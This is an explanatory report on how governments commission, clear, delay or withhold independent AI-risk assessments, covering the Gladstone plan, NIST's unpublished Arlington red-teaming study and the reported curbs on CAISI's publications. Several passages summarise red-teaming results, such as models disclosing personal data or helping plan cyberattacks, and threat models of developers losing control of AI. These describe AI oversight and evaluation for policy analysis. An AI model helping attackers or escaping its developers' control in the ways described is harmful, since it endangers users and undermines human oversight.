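# How governments handle independent scientific advice on AI risk that conflicts with official plans

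## How governments obtain scientific advice on AI risk, and where it can be stopped

To make policy on artificial intelligence, governments need advice on what it can do and what harm it could cause. Few ministers or officials can judge this themselves, so governments employ testers, appoint committees, hire contractors and invite outside scientists. Much of the advice concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and private companies build nearly all of these. Sometimes the advice contradicts an official plan, meaning a policy, programme or military doctrine the government has already committed to. For example, a ministry that has promised hospitals a new model may learn from its own testers that the model leaks patient records.

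The sponsor of an assessment is the government body that commissions, funds or hosts it. An assessment is independent if its authors, not the sponsor, decide what it concludes. Government employees can therefore write an independent assessment. This definition doesn't settle who may publish the assessment, and many disputes begin over that question.

### Who gives the advice

Six kinds of adviser supply most of the assessments. Their usual arrangements, which vary from country to country, are these:

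| Adviser | Who pays | Who appoints | Who holds the evidence | Who decides on publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing body inside a ministry | The ministry | The ministry or the head of government's office | The developer, which lends access to the model | The testing body, under its ministry and within terms agreed with the developer |
| Standing committee | The ministry it advises | The minister | Mostly other researchers and the ministry | The committee or the ministry, depending on its rules |
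| Paid contractor | The commissioning department | The department, by contract | The contractor | Whoever the contract names |
| Legislative auditor | The legislature | The legislature, alone or with the executive | The department under audit and its suppliers | The auditor |
| International panel | The host government or organisation | The host and the participating countries | Other researchers, and companies where they choose to disclose | The panel's chair and its host |
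| Company scientists | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer |

Testing bodies are the newest of the six. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, is part of the Commerce Department. Their work includes red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave. The AI Safety Institute (2024) described itself as both an independent evaluator and part of a ministry, which is consistent only if the ministry does not interfere with its conclusions.

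The best evidence on committees and contractors is British and older than any AI testing body. *Missing Evidence* (Sedley 2016), an inquiry by a former appeal judge for the charity Sense about Science, examined research that government departments had commissioned from outsiders and then published late. None of its nine case studies concerns AI, but the contracts and the excuses for delay are relevant to AI research too. British principles from 2010 allow scientific advisers to speak publicly about their advice, even where it conflicts with policy, subject to normal confidentiality. Contractors' freedom to publish depends on their contracts. According to witnesses, these usually say that the department shall not unreasonably withhold permission to publish, but the contract for one study of food banks suggested that the department owned the results and could block them without giving a reason.

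A legislative auditor answers to parliament and publishes on its own authority, but it still has to get its evidence from the body it audits. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in Michigan, where the state's auditor general examined an algorithmic system at the unemployment agency. The agency relied on an outside developer, FAST Enterprises, to answer data requests, and failed to give the auditor credible, complete and timely data.

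International panels mostly review existing research. The countries that met at Bletchley, England, in 2023 agreed to such a review of AI risk. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the resulting report, and the AI Security Institute coordinates it.

Company scientists know the most, but their findings reach the public mainly through the system card, a document in which a developer reports tests of a model by its own staff and by outsiders. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the frontier companies largely control what gets tested, who tests it, who pays, and what the public learns. Any other adviser who wants to examine an unreleased model has to ask these companies for access.

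### One assessment from commission to decision

Suppose the ministry with the hospital plan considers an assessment of the model before its release. The assessment must pass six stages, and different people can stop it at each one.

Advice can first be stopped at the commissioning stage. The ministry can decline to ask for it, or can ask whether the model writes accurate summaries but not whether strangers can extract records from it. Jonathan Portes, an economist who gave evidence to Sedley, thought stricter publication rules would make this worse, because ministers who know they cannot hold a report back will commission fewer. Sedley answered that the departments with public research registers were among the most active in research. That is some reassurance, though departments that do a lot of research may simply have more reason to keep a register.

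Testers also need access to the model. All five major US frontier laboratories let CAISI test models before release, but the agreements are voluntary, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (May 2026). Evaluators outside government need the developer's permission as well as access, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats.

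A developer can also grant access but still prevent a serious test. The AI Safety Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists what its testers need: a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, the ability to switch off safeguards, a way to train the model further, and regular talks with the company's own evaluators. It sorts tests into three tiers. Automated tests take a few days, standard tests with some human effort take one to two weeks, and the deepest tests, with full expert red teaming, can take several weeks. AISI reserves the deepest tier for large jumps in capability and for worrying results in the lower tiers. A developer that hands over the model ten days before launch in practice rules out that tier. Kalkar and colleagues propose letting evaluators return a finding of "insufficient evidence", so that a company gains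 nothing by withholding what they need.

At the drafting stage, AISI takes the unusual step of writing and approving its experiments, and a draft report with the kind of headline claims to expect, before it receives the model. The stated purpose is to save time and protect quality. The practice would also help in a dispute, because anyone who could compare the plan with the final report would notice a missing test, though softer wording is harder to detect. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes an implicit pressure on outside assessors, which works without anyone giving an instruction, to avoid findings that could end their access to future models.

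A report must then be cleared for publication, often by both the company and the government. The company checks that it reveals no secrets. OpenAI, for example, supports outside assessors in publishing detailed work after a "confidentiality and accuracy review". A survey of developers by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit organisation, listed arrangements ranging from free publication after the model's release to publication by the company after its own review. The government then checks for security, legal and political problems. In Britain the political check was the Grid, which advisers in the prime minister's office used to schedule announcements across government. Fiona Fox of the Science Media Centre told Sedley that a 200-page report on mental health had been delayed because two of its pages, on recession and depression, clashed with a speech on the economy. In the United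 States, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September, so outsiders could not compare a clearance decision with the rules for testing.

A cleared report may still go unpublished. AISI's policy is to publish only selected results. In June 2026, US officials told CAISI to halt its public reports, though its internal testing continued, according to unnamed "people familiar with the matter" cited in the Hindustan Times article *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

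The last stage is the decision, and nobody making it has to read the report. AISI is not a regulator and disclaims responsibility for what developers release. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that no one in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. Officials can also decide before the evidence is ready. England's health department ran a pilot that let patients register with a doctor outside their own area, and asked the evaluators for an interim report while they were still analysing the data. Their final report showed that only 43 of 345 eligible practices had joined, and 15 of those had attracted no patients from outside their area. It came out in the same week as a new national contract that gave everyone that choice.

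### Six ways to stop advice

Reporters and politicians tend to call all of this suppression. The word fits only some of it. The hospital model can supply an invented example of each act:

- Suppression is keeping an assessment from its intended readers because of what it says. The minister reads that the model leaks patient records and orders the testers to delete the report.
- Delay is releasing an assessment only after the decision it bears on, or giving no date for it. The ministry puts the report online a week after the hospitals have signed.
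- Classification restricts an assessment by law to people with security clearance. An official marks the report secret, and the hospital managers, who have no clearance, never see it.
- Sidelining is leaving advisers in place while deciding without them. The testers keep their jobs and their laboratory, and the minister approves the model on the word of its developer.
- Disowning is letting a report appear while stating that it does not represent the government's view. The ministry publishes the finding under a notice that it reflects the opinion of its authors alone.
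- Removal takes away the adviser and leaves the advice. The chief tester loses her post on the morning of her evidence to parliament.

These acts can overlap, and marking a report secret may be a way to suppress it. But suppression is the only one defined partly by motive, so anyone alleging it has to show that motive, not just that the report never appeared.

### Good reasons to withhold, and how to test them

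Sponsors do have good reasons to withhold or delay findings. A finding may help attackers by explaining how to strip a model of its safeguards. It may also contain a company's trade secrets. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that evaluators who work inside a developer's offices come across sensitive information incidentally. In other cases, the draft may be unfinished and wrong. Publishing research and policy together is also defensible. Nicola Blackwood, who then chaired the House of Commons science committee, told Sedley that criticism without a government response could damage confidence where public safety was at stake.

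One way to test a sponsor's reason for withholding a report is to look at how much it withholds. Secrets and attack methods usually fill only part of a report, so a sponsor with an honest worry can cut that part and release the rest. Charnock and colleagues would give developers a narrow right to redact sensitive information and leave editorial control with the evaluators, who would state whether a cut affects the conclusions. Kalkar and colleagues would send the full report to the company and an oversight body, and give the public a statement of what the evaluators examined, the overall result and its limits. A sponsor that withholds even the conclusions needs a stronger justification. The test is imperfect for AI because attackers may learn where to look just from the finding that a model can break into a certain kind of system.

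When the sponsor set the restriction also matters. In 2013 the British government rejected a minimum price for alcohol on the day a University of Sheffield study of the idea came out. The study estimated that a minimum price of 45p per unit would prevent about 625 deaths a year after ten years, against 15 for the measure the government preferred. A member of parliament complained that the health department had held the study back. The researchers replied that nobody had barred them from publishing and that they had agreed the timing at the outset. Their reply is evidence against suppression, but the timing was still a form of delay, because the public could not weigh the study's findings before the decision.

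Other cases depend on whether the sponsor treats welcome and unwelcome findings alike, and whether its excuse fits the record. In December 2012 the home secretary, Theresa May, cited an estimate that every hundred additional immigrants left 23 British workers without jobs. Civil servants who reanalysed the evidence found little sign of such an effect when the economy was strong. On 4 March 2014 the BBC reported that the prime minister's office was blocking their paper, and sources there said it was unfinished. The Home Office published it two days later. The environment department blamed quality checks for the food bank study's eight-month delay. But a steering committee from three departments had approved the report, and its researchers recalled that the first review was positive and that worries about policy came later.

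A government can have real doubts about a report's quality and still be wrong to withhold it. The Home Office declined to publish a University of Bristol report that advised against raising the minimum age for a marriage visa from 18 to 21. The researchers had revised the report after two external reviewers criticised the first draft for unsupported statements and sampling bias. They published it themselves in 2007. The government raised the age anyway, and in 2011 the Supreme Court held the change invalid because there was no robust evidence that it would deter forced marriages. Sedley thought the Home Office should have published the report together with its own critique.

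Disorganisation, rather than deliberate suppression, may explain many cases in which governments don't publish the advice they receive. Rutter's *Cock-up, not conspiracy, conceals evidence for policy* argues that the Sedley inquiry looked for a conspiracy and found muddle. Much of the inquiry supports that reading. Sedley found no recent evidence of indefinite suppression, and he found departments that could not say what research they had commissioned. But he also found good evidence of delay, and he could find no reason except politics for the delay to a review of foreign drug laws.

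### Comparing cases

Six questions bring out the differences between one case and another:

1. What did the advisers conclude or recommend?
2. Which official plan did that contradict?
3. Who had the power to stop it?
4. What did those people do?
5. What came out in the end?
6. Does the account rest on documents, on named people or on unnamed sources?

The answer to the last question limits how well the others can be answered. A court judgment or a released draft can show a motive. An unnamed official can report an instruction to stop publishing, but readers cannot check whether the official knew the reason or had a quarrel with whoever gave the instruction.

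Even a well-documented set of cases is a biased sample, because nobody outside government sees advice that a sponsor has successfully suppressed. Sedley wanted a count, so he asked 24 departments and two agencies for lists of their research. Four departments and both agencies supplied full lists, but ten departments replied that finding the information would cost too much, and he had to rely on cases that the press or others had already reported. He recommended a central public register, which would have shown how many studies existed and which were missing. When Baroness O'Neill asked about the register in the House of Lords a year later, the minister replied that departments could already publish their research (Hansard, 2017).

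Without such a register, it is hard to estimate the total number of cases from the known ones. If nine cases are known, the total would be ten if 90% come to light, but ninety if only 10% do. For advice on AI, the share that comes to light may well be low, since secrecy laws cover some of the evidence and company confidentiality covers much of the rest. But the known cases also underrepresent advice that governments accept without a fight, because it attracts little notice. In 2008, for example, a British review recommended slowing the growth of biofuels, to which the government had committed itself, and the report was published within six months of being commissioned.

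## Two US government reports on AI risk, one disowned and one never published

Under President Biden, two parts of the US government obtained outside assessments of AI risk. The State Department hired a small company, Gladstone AI, to write a plan for preventing AI catastrophes. Gladstone released the plan in March 2024 with a notice that its views were not the government's. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards agency within the Commerce Department, helped organise a two-day test of commercial AI systems in October 2024 and never published the resulting report.

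### The State Department's action plan

Gladstone was a four-person firm that two brothers, Jeremie and Edouard Harris, had founded in 2021 to brief officials on AI safety. In GZERO's *Avoiding extinction*, an interview about the report, Jeremie Harris said that after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, the brothers concluded that AI was about to become much more capable, and they briefed everyone from cabinet secretaries to junior officials. They came across a State Department team that already saw the importance of ever larger models. The team commissioned an assessment in the autumn of 2022, about a month before ChatGPT came out. The assessment cost $250,000, according to TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024).

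The officials who ordered the report therefore took the danger seriously before the first interview, and Gladstone's alarm probably did not surprise them. Any resistance was more likely to come from elsewhere in the government.

Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) spent thirteen months on their plan, *Defense in Depth*, and spoke to more than 200 people, including American, British and Canadian officials, cloud companies, security experts, safety organisations and staff of the frontier laboratories. Gladstone also held workshops where specialists in weapons of mass destruction from across the US government looked for faults in its analysis and recommendations. The evidence was thus mostly expert opinion, some of it given privately by laboratory staff.

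The authors warned of two main dangers. Someone could use an advanced AI system as a weapon, for example to cripple a power grid, or a developer could lose control of a system it had built. They said competition made both more likely. Laboratories were racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people in all economically and strategically relevant work, and this gave them reason to neglect safety and the protection of their models from theft. The authors thought that, in the worst case, the most advanced systems could threaten humanity with extinction.

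Gladstone also asked experts at the laboratories for their personal estimates of the chance that an AI incident in 2024 could have "global and irreversible effects". The answers ranged from 4% to 20%, according to Egan's CNN report, *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*. No such incident occurred, but that is weak evidence against the estimates, since even a 20% risk leaves an 80% chance that nothing happens. A better reason to doubt them is that the survey was informal, and Gladstone itself warned of significant bias in the answers.

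The plan had five parts. In the first one to three years, the executive branch would impose temporary safeguards on developers, control exports of the inputs to advanced AI, and set up an observatory to monitor the field. It would also train officials, agree on warning signs and write contingency plans for AI emergencies. The government would fund safety research and standards. Congress would then replace the temporary safeguards with permanent rules. Finally, the United States would seek to write the safeguards into international law, with an international agency to verify compliance.

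Gladstone's most drastic proposals concerned what developers may build and release. A new regulator, the Frontier AI Systems Administration, would license advanced models. The government would limit how much compute, or calculation, developers could use to train a model. Under a liability law, people could face civil and criminal penalties for damage done by AI. There would also be penalties for releasing the weights of powerful models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model and try to remove its safeguards.

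To work out how strict such rules should be, Gladstone used an "AI breakout timeline", the time someone would need to train a model from scratch that equals the best in existence. If the government's contingency planners needed 18 months to prepare for a new capability, regulators would set the limits so that nobody could reach it in less time. Gladstone's worked example used 18 months for a model equivalent to GPT-4, under worst-case assumptions.

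These proposals went well beyond the official plan. Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, but not to obtain a licence. When CNN asked about the Gladstone report, White House spokesperson Robyn Patterson called the order the most significant action by any government on AI and promised to urge Congress to pass bipartisan legislation. In the statement CNN quoted, she took no position on licences or compute limits.

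The State Department responded with a disclaimer. A notice on the report's first page makes the authors responsible for the contents and adds that their views "do not reflect" those of the department or the government. American agencies routinely put such notices on contractors' work, so this one shows little about what officials thought of the argument. A department official did repeat the point to CNN, while confirming that the department had commissioned the report. This was a mild form of disowning, since readers could still see the full argument, though the government did not have to answer it.

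Outside experts also had doubts. David Bader, who directs a data science institute at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told TheStreet that there was "a lot of hype" but also many real threats, and he thought the plan was good. Interviews can establish what insiders fear but not whether those fears are justified, and many of the best-informed people worked for companies that gain when others believe their products are powerful. Gladstone said it had also sought out sceptics, and officials had few alternatives in 2023, when government testing of frontier models had barely begun. Harris and colleagues conceded that some of their recommendations might be flawed and needed vetting by specialists, and that regulation could do harm if AGI arrived more slowly than expected.

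The drastic recommendations have not become law. Congress has created no licensing agency for AI and set no limit on training compute, and the proposed international agency does not exist. Gladstone wanted mandatory safeguards, but developers still submit their models for federal testing voluntarily. The White House's 2026 testing framework initially went against the recommendation on weights by exempting open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, according to the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation. In August 2026 Wired reported that the White House planned to include such models once they reached frontier level.

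The influence of the milder recommendations is harder to trace. The United States had restricted exports of advanced chips since October 2022, and the Commerce Department had announced CAISI in November 2023, so later work on exports, testing and standards may have had nothing to do with Gladstone. The margin of safety that Gladstone wanted looks far off. According to the Center for AI Safety, Britain's AISI found that leading open-weight models trailed closed ones in cyber capabilities by four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025. This lag is different from a breakout timeline, which measures how long a newcomer would need to train a model from scratch, but a newcomer has little need to do that if it can download a model only months behind the best.

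Gladstone continued its work without its sponsor. In June 2024 it announced a series of briefings and a policy guide for Congress, condensed from the 280-page plan, and called on members to explore licensing, liability and whistleblower protection (Gladstone AI, 2024).

### Two days of testing in Arlington

NIST's exercise was narrower, but it produced evidence that Gladstone's interviews could not, because the testers used the products directly. It grew out of Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a research programme that NIST announced in June 2024. NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* rules out oversight and certification as purposes of the programme, so companies could take part without risking a regulatory penalty.

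NIST's partner was Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that runs public tests of AI systems. It recruited the testers through an online round open to any adult US resident. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025), the organisers' own account, puts enrolment at 457. The organisers invited the 30 highest scorers to Arlington, Virginia, where CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in information security, met from 24 to 26 October 2024. Wired first reported the exercise in August 2025. The Decoder's summary of that report, *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, puts the number of researchers at around 40, perhaps because it counts people beyond the invited testers.

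The testers worked on four companies' systems:

- Llama, Meta's language model, whose weights are public
- Anote, a platform for developing and refining AI models
- an avatar generator from Synthesia, which makes videos of artificial presenters
- a security system from Robust Intelligence, now part of Cisco.

Company representatives attended the exercise. In *Red Teaming 2*, one of the testers recalled talking to staff from the federal cybersecurity agency, the White House science office and NIST, so several parts of the government knew about it.

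The testers, working in two teams, tried to make the systems produce prohibited output in six categories of risk. The categories came from NIST AI 600-1, the agency's guide to the risks of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or video. The testers then judged how useful the categories were for testing, so NIST was in effect inviting criticism of its own guidance.

The testers found 139 new ways to make the systems fail. Some systems gave false information, disclosed personal data or helped plan cyberattacks. The testers also found that NIST had defined some of its risk categories too vaguely for practical use.

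The figure of 139 from Arlington is hard to interpret without the report. News accounts don't give the number of attempts, so readers can't calculate a failure rate, and the total combines four products that do different jobs. NIST did publish a report on the wider ARIA pilot, which included the online round. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) covers seven applications from five organisations, and its appendix (NIST, 2025) gives counts of successes as well as failures. In one calibrated set of judgements, annotators recorded 49 violations of an application's rules and 218 cases with no violation, a failure rate of about 18%.

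The complaint about vague categories may matter more for policy than the failures, because a company can fix a faulty product, but a vague category affects everyone who uses NIST's guidance to decide what to test. The organisers had half expected the complaint. Kennedy and colleagues write that the exercise was meant to address several criticisms of red teaming, including that popular lists of AI risks are too general to guide most tests. This is a reason to want the testers' evidence on each category. Alice Qian Zhang, a doctoral candidate at Carnegie Mellon University, took part and spoke to Wired under her own name. She thought publication might have helped to show how NIST's framework works in real tests, according to MPost's *NIST’s Unpublished AI Risk Study Remains Shelved Amid Administrative Change* (2025), another summary of Wired's story.

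### Why the report stayed unpublished

The testers and organisers finished the report near the end of Biden's term. One of the testers confirmed in *unofficial publication (2025)* that it was never published, and left readers to infer the reason from the remark that "it was January 2025". NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment to Wired. Zhang spoke about the report's value rather than why it was not published, so the evidence about motive comes almost entirely from people Wired did not name.

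Several of these people said the findings stayed unpublished to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. The timing fits this explanation, and Trump had already signalled that he would revoke Biden's orders on AI. MPost reports that NIST held back several other AI documents for the same reason. If this account is right, Biden's officials or career staff may well have made the decision before anyone in the new administration asked for it. That would still be suppression, but there would be no order to find, and the new administration may not have known the report existed.

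One anonymous participant suspected dislike of the subject matter, especially anything that looked like diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). The administration's hostility to DEI makes this plausible, but the ARIA pilot report counts against it. NIST published that report in November 2025, under Trump, even though its instructions to testers describe one task as a stand-in for risks such as "harmful bias". Reviewers screening thoroughly for the subject should have caught that phrase, though they may have missed it because it was in an appendix.

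The pilot report may also have been easier to clear because its tasks were harmless substitutes for the real dangers. For example, testers tried to make a system reveal the plots of television series, which stood in for private or dangerous information. The failures in Arlington involved personal data and cyberattacks, in well-known products. Officials could reasonably have worried about helping attackers, and the companies could have objected, but NIST could have cut the methods and still published the criticism of its own categories.

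Other participants guessed that the government now cared most about threats such as AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction, and also wanted closer ties with large technology companies. This change in priorities could explain why nobody in the agency fought for the report, but it explains less well why NIST could not put a finished document online.

A former NIST employee told Wired that releasing such studies was already "very difficult" under Biden, and compared the situation with the political suppression of research on climate change and tobacco. If the difficulty began under Biden, the election can't be the whole explanation.

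These explanations could all be true. A slow clearance process could have left the report waiting in January 2025, and officials who expected the new president to dislike it would then have had little reason to hurry. The fear of a clash has the most support because several people described it, though they may all have heard it from the same colleague. A freedom-of-information request might obtain internal emails or a clearance file, which would help settle the question.

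### What the Action Plan asked of NIST

Two proposals in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, bear on the dispute. The administration wanted NIST to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, the general guidance on managing AI risks that AI 600-1 supplements for generative AI. It also wanted several agencies, including NIST, to organise a hackathon to test AI systems for transparency, functionality, user control and security vulnerabilities.

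The hackathon resembles what NIST and Humane Intelligence had done nine months earlier. The administration evidently did not object to red teaming itself, so NIST is less likely to have dropped the report because the government had lost interest in this kind of testing. An objection to the risk categories is more consistent with the Action Plan.

The testers and the administration both wanted changes to NIST's guidance, but for different reasons. The testers asked whether each category was clear enough for someone to recognise a failure, while the administration objected to certain subjects. These concerns can conflict over misinformation, which was among the risks tested in Arlington. Systems will produce false statements whether or not the framework mentions them, but fewer developers may check for them if it doesn't. The administration's supporters can argue that a government agency should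 not decide what counts as misinformation, and a vague definition would strengthen their case. The unpublished report could have informed that argument, because the testers had tried to apply the definitions.

Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, still cited AI 600-1, along with the Action Plan, in an August letter to the Commerce Department about CAISI. Officials had reportedly halted CAISI's public reports that June.

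### Who held a copy, and who could publish it

Gladstone had the report and was free to release it, either under its contract or with the department's consent. The firm dated the text 26 February 2024 and published it on 11 March. TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI* shows that a reporter had a copy before then. By that point, trying to block the report would have drawn more attention to it, while a disclaimer had no downside for the department.

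More people worked on the Arlington report. Testers helped write it, Humane Intelligence organised the work, and Wired learned enough to describe the findings in some detail. Staff from the four companies attended the testing and could apply the lessons to their own products. Leaving the report unpublished mainly hurt other developers and users of NIST's guidance.

However, only NIST could issue the report as a NIST document, and much of the report's value depended on that. The Bristol researchers could release their marriage-visa report themselves when the Home Office declined to publish it, and it was still a university study. Criticism of NIST's categories has more effect when NIST publishes it, because the agency then has to defend the categories or change them, whereas it can ignore the same text on a tester's personal website.

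Although the report was never published, Kennedy and colleagues presented the exercise's design and findings at the next CAMLIS conference, in October 2025. The colleagues included Reva Schwartz, the lead author of NIST's plan for the ARIA pilot, who by then worked elsewhere. The group named NIST as their partner in the online round, but for Arlington they credited only "an undisclosed U.S. government partner".

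## The US testing centre told to stop publishing its findings in 2026

NIST, which left the Arlington report unpublished, also houses CAISI. In June 2026 officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. CAISI still published three more by the end of September, all on Chinese models. The halt was therefore partial at most, and nearly all the evidence about its purpose comes from unnamed sources in news reports.

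### A new name and a narrower mission

The Commerce Department set up the centre in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Its early staff came from government, universities and the AI industry. Paul Christiano, who had run a safety team at OpenAI, became head of AI safety in April 2024, according to FedScoop's *Commerce adds five members to AI Safety Institute leadership*. A consortium of more than 200 companies, universities, unions and non-profits contributed to its work.

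On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety". He complained that governments had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The centre would focus on what he called "demonstrable risks", which Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) lists as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would also defend American companies against foreign regulation.

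Two of CAISI's new tasks matter for the later dispute. It was to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, and to look for hidden weaknesses in foreign adversaries' AI systems, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. A month later, the AI Action Plan added a third task of studying whether Chinese models repeated Communist Party talking points or censored their answers, and publishing the results "as appropriate".

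Some critics thought the centre had moved too close to the companies. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, objected that CAISI was now industry's main point of contact in government, whereas the old institute was also meant to work with academics and civil society. But she said the narrowing began in the Biden years. At the institute's first public workshop, in November 2023, NIST proposed a working group on society and technology, which later became a group on safety and security.

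CAISI has always been small. Congress gives it $10 million a year, about an eighth of what Britain spends on AISI. Transformer puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million, because it also has a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years. A bill before Congress would raise the centre's funding to $20 million, the most a House committee's spending limit allows.

### Two directors and a missing web page

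In April 2026 Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at Anthropic, became head of CAISI. He left four days later, after the White House asked him to resign. Some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by the Hindustan Times. Burns had hardly had time to produce any advice, so his removal was presumably a reaction to his background rather than to a finding.

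His successor was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's science office during Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after three months. The administration gave no reason, NDTV reported, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. Some accounts say the White House forced Fall out too, but the evidence is much weaker than in Burns's case.

In May, between these two departures, the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explaining why. The Journal's sources said White House officials had ordered the removal while they were finishing an executive order on AI. The testing seems to have continued.

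### What Executive Order 14409 set up

Trump signed the order on 2 June. Published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), it creates a classified way of measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to the most capable models.

Three bodies lead the work: the Treasury, the federal cybersecurity agency and the National Security Agency (NSA), the part of the Pentagon that intercepts foreign communications and protects military systems. They must consult several others, including the commerce secretary, who acts through NIST's director. The order does not name CAISI.

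The process has four steps:

1. The lead agencies build the classified tests and set a threshold of cyber capability. A model above it is a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building meets the definition. The NSA's director decides, after consulting White House officials, the cybersecurity agency and others in the Pentagon.
3. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other "trusted partners".
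4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

None of this is compulsory, and the order rules out using these provisions to create a licence or permit for new models. An earlier draft, from May, allowed the government up to 90 days, while some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The draft also left the commerce secretary out of the consultations. The department that houses CAISI thus gained a little influence before the order was signed, though only as one of several participants.

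The order is less clear about who decides what to share. It directs the lead agencies to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and the next sentence assigns "such a determination" to the NSA's director. Senator Ted Budd read this as giving the director control over sharing. The phrase more naturally refers to the decision on which models count as covered, which would leave sharing to the lead agencies jointly. On either reading, Commerce has no veto, and the order does not provide for informing the public.

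The order set no threshold, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out, and gave the agencies until 1 August to develop one. The voluntary design could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the dangers. The same analysis notes that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency either. CAISI had published its findings by choice, which made it easier for officials to stop publication.

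Nothing in the order requires CAISI to stop publishing. The classified tests concern cyber capabilities, so even a broad reading of the order would not justify withholding findings about biology or Chinese censorship.

### The instruction and the evidence for it

On 9 June the Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they implemented the order. It named one of them, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who advises the president on cybersecurity. As reported, the halt was temporary but had no end date.

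In the statement the Journal quoted, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. She said that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and that the whole administration was "working closely together". She also praised Cairncross for protecting Americans while promoting innovation.

No written instruction to CAISI has become public. Several later accounts rely on the Journal, so they add less confirmation than their number suggests. Budd's letter to the White House cites it as the source for the halt, and Khanna's letter to the Commerce Department cites it alongside Transformer's article. But the Journal spoke to several people, and its account fits with the removal of the web page and with the order, which favours security agencies. Someone probably gave the instruction, but its exact scope is unknown. If it covered every assessment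 of every model, it did not last long.

### What CAISI published afterwards

NIST keeps a public list of the centre's announcements. The copy of 24 November 2026 shows four relevant items after the reported halt:

| Publication | Date | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai | Completed 8 July, released 17 July | General ability, cyberattacks, resistance to hijacking, safeguards |
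| Preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, from China's Moonshot AI, with AISI | Released 23 July, updated 12 August | Cyberattacks |
| Assessment of GLM-5.3, also from Z.ai | Late September | Includes cyberattacks |
| Key practices for incidents in training and evaluation | Between the centre's renaming in the autumn and 24 November | How to prepare for and respond to incidents |

The date of the GLM-5.3 assessment comes from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. Reuters' *Chinese AI model completes complex cyberattacks in tests, raises concerns* reports that NIST called the model the most capable open-weight system so far for cyber tasks and estimated that it was about four months behind the leading American ones. The document on incidents uses the centre's newest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence,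 so it must date from after the renaming.

AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, published on 8 November, therefore went too far in describing the centre as having stopped publishing its research. A narrower claim about American models is better supported, because the list contains no new report devoted to one.

That absence began before the halt. The last items on the list that look like separate assessments of American models are two joint tests with AISI, both done when the centre was still called the AI Safety Institute. In the year between Lutnick's renaming and the Journal's story, the model evaluations that stand out on the list are of DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. The instruction may have blocked a nearly finished report on an American model, but the public record doesn't show an established series that stopped with the halt.

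CAISI's assessments of Chinese models did change. In August Khanna, citing press reports, complained that they no longer covered propaganda and censorship. The GLM-5.2 assessment supports his complaint, since none of its sections covers either topic. CAISI ran that model on its own servers, so it could have asked about Tiananmen Square as easily as about computer security.

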